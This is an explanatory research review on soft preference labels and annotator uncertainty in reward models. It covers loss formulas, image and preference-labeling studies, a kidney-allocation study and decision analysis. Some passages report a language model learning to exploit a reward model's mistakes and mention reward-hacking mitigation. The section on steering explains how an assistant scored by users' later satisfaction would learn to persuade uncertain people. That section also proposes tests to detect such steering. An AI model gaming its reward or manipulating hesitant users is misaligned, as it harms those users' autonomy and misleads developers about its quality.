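### The soft-label loss

Let q be the probability on the label, and let p be the probability that the reward model currently gives to A under the Bradley-Terry formula. The penalty for the comparison, usually called the loss, is

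loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

When q is 1, the second term vanishes and this becomes the ordinary penalty for a pick of A.

The gradient is how fast the loss rises as A's score pulls ahead of B's. The loss changes with p at the rate (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), and p changes with the gap between the scores at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

gradient = p − q.

Training widens the gap when the gradient is negative and narrows it when the gradient is positive.

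| Model's probability for A | Gradient after a pick of A | Gradient after a label of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

A label that simply picks A always widens the gap. A label of 0.6 widens it gently until the model reaches 0.6, then stops. If the model starts at 0.9, the 0.6 label narrows the gap.

Ten soft labels of 0.6 for reply A have the same total gradient as six picks of A and four of B. If people who are 60% sure that A is better pick it 60% of the time, soft labels therefore train a reward model toward the same rewards as picks do, with less noise. If they always pick A, soft labels keep the gap between the two replies' rewards from growing without limit.

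The loss still treats how sure someone is and how strongly they prefer an option as one quantity, because it can adjust only the gap between the two options' rewards. Suppose Tom is certain that A is slightly better. If he reports a probability of 1, training widens the gap without limit, as if A were far better. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) recommends that guidelines attach a number such as 70% to "slightly better". That would stop Tom's gap at 0.85, but it would also record him as only 70% sure.

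Developers can also keep the picks and weight each one by the strength of the preference. In one version tested in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". If the model scores the rejected reply higher by a gap of 3, the loss is 3.05 for a slight preference and 9.15 for a strong one. This limits the damage from annotators' mistakes, which are more common among slight preferences. But Tom's pick still pushes the gap upwards without limit, though more slowly.

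*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found that the soft-label loss worked poorly for training language models directly on comparisons when most labels were only modestly confident. A language model can match such labels accurately and still write worse text. For a label q, the paper's alternative multiplies the gap by 2q − 1 before calculating the loss. A label of 0.55 then has about a tenth of its previous influence on training, and a label of 0.5 has none.

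This worked better on standard benchmarks, but an AI model supplied the labels, so they didn't record any person's hesitation. Ignoring evenly split pairs also seems risky for questions of value. If annotators are torn about the dying father, a label of 0.5 trains the model to favour neither reply, but with the alternative loss the model learns nothing from the pair and keeps any leaning it already had.

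### Soft labels for images

The best evidence for asking each annotator for probabilities comes from image labeling. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) had 248 people label 1,000 small photographs from ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Earlier annotators had disagreed about most of the images. Each person gave the most likely category and its probability, could add a second category and its probability, and marked any categories they considered impossible. If someone gave 70% to "truck" and 20% to "automobile", the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the categories that person had not ruled out.

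They compared these labels, from about six people per image, with an older set in which about 51 people per image had each picked one category. They trained image-recognition models on each set and tested them on other images from the older set, using the soft-label loss extended to ten categories. The average loss was 2.03 after training on single-category labels, 1.33 with 51 people's picks and 1.37 with six people's probabilities. Six people's probabilities were therefore nearly as useful as 51 people's picks, although giving probabilities took considerably longer per answer.

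Some of the improvement may have had little to do with what annotators knew. Labels that Collins and colleagues call "uniform" reduced the loss to 1.60. If these spread the probability evenly, as the name suggests, about two-thirds of the improvement came from discouraging overconfident predictions in general. The six people were also asked to consider how 100 other workers might answer, so their probabilities mixed their own doubts with guesses about other people's answers.

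*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separates two benefits of collecting several answers per image. The answers can correct a wrong label, and they can show how doubtful the label is. In the study, 480 people looked at handwritten digits and computer-generated blends of two digits, with about six people per image. For each digit from 0 to 9, they answered "yes", "no" or "unsure".

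The researchers trained small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on soft labels made from everyone's answers. The table shows one network's results on images where annotators disagreed. The last three columns give the distance between its predictions and people's answers, measured as relative information, as in Cooke's accuracy score, so lower is better.

| | Accuracy gain from new majority labels (points) | Further gain from soft labels (points) | Distance, original labels | Distance, majority labels | Distance, soft labels |
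|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | −0.2 | 2.9 | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Blended digits | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Even after the researchers had corrected the majority labels, soft labels improved accuracy modestly and brought the networks' predictions much closer to people's answers. The second improvement partly reflects the test's design, since only the soft-label networks had trained on the kind of target it used.

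The original labels for the blended digits came from a model and were a poor substitute for people's labels. The digit annotators thought most likely differed from the model's top label on about a third of the images, and networks trained on the model's labels were barely less confident on images people were unsure about. This is a reason to be cautious about soft labels simulated by AI.

Pavlovic and colleagues also tried counting "unsure" as a full yes instead of half a yes, and it made almost no difference. The exact weight may not matter much once people can mark more than one digit as possible. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that any of these results hold for language. An image of a digit also usually has an intended answer, unlike the question about the dying father.

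### Stated strength and agreement

The results for preferences between AI replies are less encouraging for asking people about their uncertainty. *ResponseRank* used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of replies and marked each preference as "clear" or "slight". Its method ranks several comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking, instead of converting these words into probabilities.

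Suppose one annotator had a clear preference in the first comparison and a slight one in the second. Let s₁ and s₂ be the reward model's gaps in favour of the chosen replies. The method maximises

exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂)/(exp(s₂) + 1).

With gaps of 2 and 0.5, this is 0.46. If the model has the gaps the wrong way round, it is only 0.14.

The researchers trained each version 30 times and tested it on RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons in which the better answer is known. Using stated strength improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over the ordinary method, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Using agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points, and training needed about 30% fewer pairs to reach the ordinary method's final accuracy. Using response times did not help, perhaps because they included time annotators spent writing explanations.

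This is not a fair comparison of asking people and measuring agreement, because the agreement signal needs three extra judgements for every pair, while stated strength takes one extra click. The form also had only two levels, and two comparisons with the same mark give the method no information about their relative strength. More importantly, "slight" describes how much better a reply is, so the experiment did not test whether knowing how sure people are helps. The result does show that developers can't count on a simple strength question to improve a reward model.

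In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested soft labels more directly by comparing them with majority labels. Each soft label was the share of annotators who preferred a reply. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks for reward models trained on two of their datasets.

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% |
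| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% |

Soft labels did better in three of the four comparisons and had better Brier scores in the same three. When Fang and colleagues trained a language model with the MultiPref reward models, it soon learned to exploit the majority-label model's mistakes. They do not report this problem for the soft-label model. These results are moderate evidence for keeping disagreement in the data, but they are not evidence about whether to ask individuals how sure they are.

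### Reward models that predict a spread

With the usual formula, a reward model can express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. A reply that everyone finds mediocre can end up with the same score as one that half of people love and half hate. Fang and colleagues therefore train a model to predict two numbers for each reply, a mean score r and a spread s:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((rA − rB)/√(sA² + sB²))

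where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. As with the noise in people's picks, comparisons alone cannot show how large the spreads are, because doubling every mean and spread leaves the probability unchanged.

Their solution is to ask about each reply separately, using two fixed standards. Suppose "acceptable" means a score of at least 0, and "excellent" means at least 2. Let z₁ and z₂ be the positions on the bell curve that correspond to the shares of judgements meeting each standard. Then

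s = (2 − 0)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = s × z₁.

If 84% of judgements call a reply at least acceptable and 16% call it excellent, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean and the spread are both 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

On MultiPref, adding a spread without these standards gave 73.2% accuracy on RewardBench, similar to the ordinary models. Adding the standards raised accuracy to between 78% and 82%. But other AI models made the judgements about the standards, and some of the improvement may have come from the information they supplied about which replies were good. Giving the ordinary model the same AI judgements, without a spread, would help to settle this.

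Researchers also use "uncertainty" for several other things that a reward model can predict. In *RewardUQ* (2026), it means uncertainty in the model's own scores, shown as upper and lower bounds on each score. This differs from disagreement among people, because a model could predict with high confidence that people are evenly split. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ratings such as good, normal and bad to predict a distribution over quality levels instead of a single score.

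*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) sorts annotations into groups that seem to reflect similar values, then divides the difference between two replies' scores by a number learned for each group. With a difference of 2, the probability that the higher-scoring reply is preferred is 0.88 in a group whose number is 1 and 0.62 in a group whose number is 4. The method can protect minority views, but it cannot distinguish hesitant members of a group from firm ones.

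Khorasani and colleagues instead learn a number for each prompt, between 0.5 and 2, and combine it with how strongly annotators said they preferred one reply over another. An AI judge preferred their model's replies to those of a model with standard training 68% of the time on one set of prompts and 65% on another. The version tested also corrected for the length of replies, so it is unclear how much the learned number contributed. The researchers point out that the number may reflect the training model's errors as well as people's uncertainty.

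Ghafouri and colleagues would divide the total variance into artifacts and real preferences. They would estimate artifacts from people's inconsistent answers, and real preferences from answers that are consistent but differ between people. This would help with careless annotators, but if Ruth wavers because she is torn, her wavering would also count as an artifact. Developers would then remove the kind of doubt they wanted to record.

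### Own doubt and other people's disagreement

Few of these experiments used a person's own uncertainty, and none used a person's own uncertainty about values.

| Information used in training | What it reflects |
|---|---|
| Probabilities for photographs | Each person's own doubt, mixed with guesses about other people |
| "Unsure" marks for digits | Each person's own doubt, averaged with disagreement between people |
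| "Clear" or "slight" preference | How strongly one person prefers a reply |
| Agreement among four annotators | Disagreement between people |
| A spread fixed by two standards | Disagreement between people, plus AI models' ratings |
| A number learned for each prompt | A model's inference, plus people's stated strength |

Perhaps no published experiment has trained an assistant on people's stated doubts about values and checked whether it behaves better. The nearest equivalent uses the kidney decisions, in which people could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient.

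### How language models handle indecision

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose which patient should get a kidney, as people had done in earlier studies. On 14 pairs of patients, 17% of people's answers went against the majority. When the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, between 0.2% and 6% of its answers went against the majority, depending on the model.

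The comparison exaggerates how rigid the models were, because 60 answers from one model are more like one person's repeated answers than like answers from 60 people. When the kidney study repeated its questions, people changed some of their answers, mostly on hard decisions. A model whose answers vary 6% of the time across a mix of easy and hard pairs may be about as changeable as a person. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a single model may advise everybody, so it matters whether its answers reflect the range of views in the population.

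The option to flip a coin gives clearer evidence, because people chose it often and the models hardly ever did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models. Replacing "flip a coin" with "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed little. Newer models may behave differently.

The researchers then trained four smaller open models on decisions by 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person for training and 10 for testing. None of the models flipped a coin before this training, but afterwards they did so in a substantial share of cases. The best model's accuracy in predicting people's answers rose from 45% to 66%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 64%.

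After training, more than 60% of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the flips that people made. If people flipped 30% of the time, as they did in the earlier survey, a model that flipped equally often but at random would be wrong on 70% of its flips and miss 70% of people's. The trained models had apparently learned that people are sometimes undecided, but very little about when.

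The models may have lacked the information to learn more. The training text described the patients but not the person deciding, and people seem to flip coins for different reasons. If half of people flip on a certain pair, no model can predict which half from the patients alone. A fairer test would compare the model's probability of flipping on each pair with the share of people who flip. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that training may need to match the whole distribution of people's answers, as soft labels do, instead of single choices.

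Even a reward model that learns people's doubts perfectly can produce a decisive assistant, because the last step of training favours high-scoring replies. The optimal language model multiplies its original odds of writing A instead of B by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two replies' reward scores and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A label of 0.55 gives a gap of 0.20. With even starting odds and a β of 0.1, the odds become exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so the assistant chooses A over B 88% of the time. With a β of 0.05, this rises to 98%.

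If both replies shown to annotators give firm advice, an assistant can't learn to do anything else from any label on that pair. So developers who want it to ask a question when people are torn need to show annotators a reply that asks one.

### When doubt should change the action

Suppose the daughter wants to know whether to tell her father today. The assistant can recommend telling him, recommend silence, or first ask her some questions. Silence is worth 0 units, and asking questions subtracts 0.5 units because it takes time and may upset her. Assume for now that her answers would reveal which choice is better for this family.

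The table shows three states of belief. In the first, telling is certainly better by 1 unit. In the second, there is a 60% chance that telling is better by 2 and a 40% chance that it is worse by 0.5. In the third, there is a 60% chance that it is better by 10 and a 40% chance that it is worse by 12.5.

| Action | Sure | Unsure, low stakes | Unsure, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend telling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
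| Recommend silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then recommend | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.5 |

If the assistant can only recommend telling or staying silent, only the average matters, and it should recommend telling in every column. Once it can ask, the best action changes in the third column. Asking there prevents a 40% chance of losing 12.5 units, an average loss of 5, which easily outweighs the burden of asking. In the second column, asking prevents an average loss of only 0.2.

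As with Omar and Leila, neither a probability of 0.6 nor the average would have been enough to tell the second column from the third. *ResponseRank* makes a related point about an AI system that has to choose between a consistently mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. The right choice depends on how much people prefer one outcome to another, not just on which one they prefer.

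Asking is less useful if the daughter cannot answer. Let a be the chance that the questions settle the matter, and suppose that the assistant recommends telling if they don't. In the third column, asking is then worth 6a + (1 − a) − 0.5, which is more than 1 only when a is above 10%. A small chance is therefore enough to justify asking in this example, but it might not be with lower stakes.

Asking the daughter questions is more likely to settle the matter if annotators disagreed but each was sure, because she probably has a firm view too. If most of them were torn, she may be as well, and the assistant could offer her two courses of action or suggest that she talk to someone who knows her father's wishes. It should defer altogether when the decision belongs to somebody else.

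An assistant can also favour actions that the daughter can reverse. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose in *Constructive Alignment* that the less sure a system is of what someone wants, the more it should preserve that person's options. If the daughter stays silent today, she can still tell her father tomorrow, but once she tells him, she cannot take the news back. Drafting a letter without sending it keeps both choices open.

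Waiting is also risky. Suppose she will know by tomorrow what is best, but there is a 10% chance that her father dies overnight. In the third column, waiting is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, much better than telling him now. If she will have learned nothing by tomorrow, waiting is worth only 0.9. Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch without experiments, and they do not settle how to measure someone's options or how much to sacrifice for those options.

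Some training methods are cautious in a simpler way. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to rewards where annotations vary more. Fang and colleagues chose replies by a low percentile of the predicted score instead of its mean. At the tenth percentile, a reply with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 2 − 1.28 × 2 = −0.56, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.36 and is preferred. Lower percentiles led to replies that another AI model rated more highly.

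Avoiding replies with a large spread of scores can protect against those that score well only because the reward model has misjudged them. It is harder to defend as a general response to contested values. In the payoff table, being unsure never made silence better than telling. An assistant that avoids every reply with a large spread would favour bland replies that nobody minds, even when a user would have welcomed a frank one.

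### Using doubt to steer people

A system that can identify who is unsure can use the same information to find the people who are easiest to influence. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. A developer might also argue that if the daughter has no settled view, the assistant doesn't wrong her by giving her one.

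The third column of the payoff table shows why an assistant might steer someone's preferences without anyone intending it. Honest questions are worth 5.5 on average. Suppose that, with the same deduction for the conversation, the assistant could always persuade her to become someone for whom telling is better by 10. If developers score the assistant by how satisfied she is afterwards, they count preferences that it produced, so persuasion is worth 9.5 and the assistant learns to persuade. If they score it by the values she would have had without the persuasion, the same conversation is worth only 0.5.

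This problem would remain even if developers were told not to record doubt. An assistant can detect hesitation from the conversation itself, and a system that treats every hesitant choice as a firm preference can also push people towards an option they never really chose. Still, the objection is a good reason to keep individual users' doubts out of anything used to increase engagement or sales. Annotators' doubts about types of question are enough to teach an assistant when to ask.

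Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably influence people and propose limits on how they do it. They would compare someone's preferences after using the system with what those preferences would probably have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor, and limit both the total change and the speed of change. They also propose that the system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. Finally, they would check whether people endorse the outcome when they look back.

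The third limit is weak by itself, because someone whom an assistant has steered may be delighted with the result. The first is more useful, but its usefulness depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is a poor standard when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For a question like the daughter's, a short balanced document seems a reasonable baseline.

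Developers could test for steering by recruiting people who say they are torn about a question and randomly assigning half to discuss it with the assistant and half to read the balanced document. If 50% of the readers end up favouring disclosure but 70% of those who used the assistant do, the assistant is moving people in one direction. It might have found better arguments, so developers should also run a version in which it presents the same considerations in the opposite order. If people's conclusions change with the order, better arguments don't explain the difference.

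When someone is unsure, an assistant has more reason to ask questions and explain the options, but it doesn't have any more right to choose the person's values. If the daughter asks what the assistant would do, it can answer and give its reasons, but it should also say that people disagree and make the case for the other choice just as carefully.
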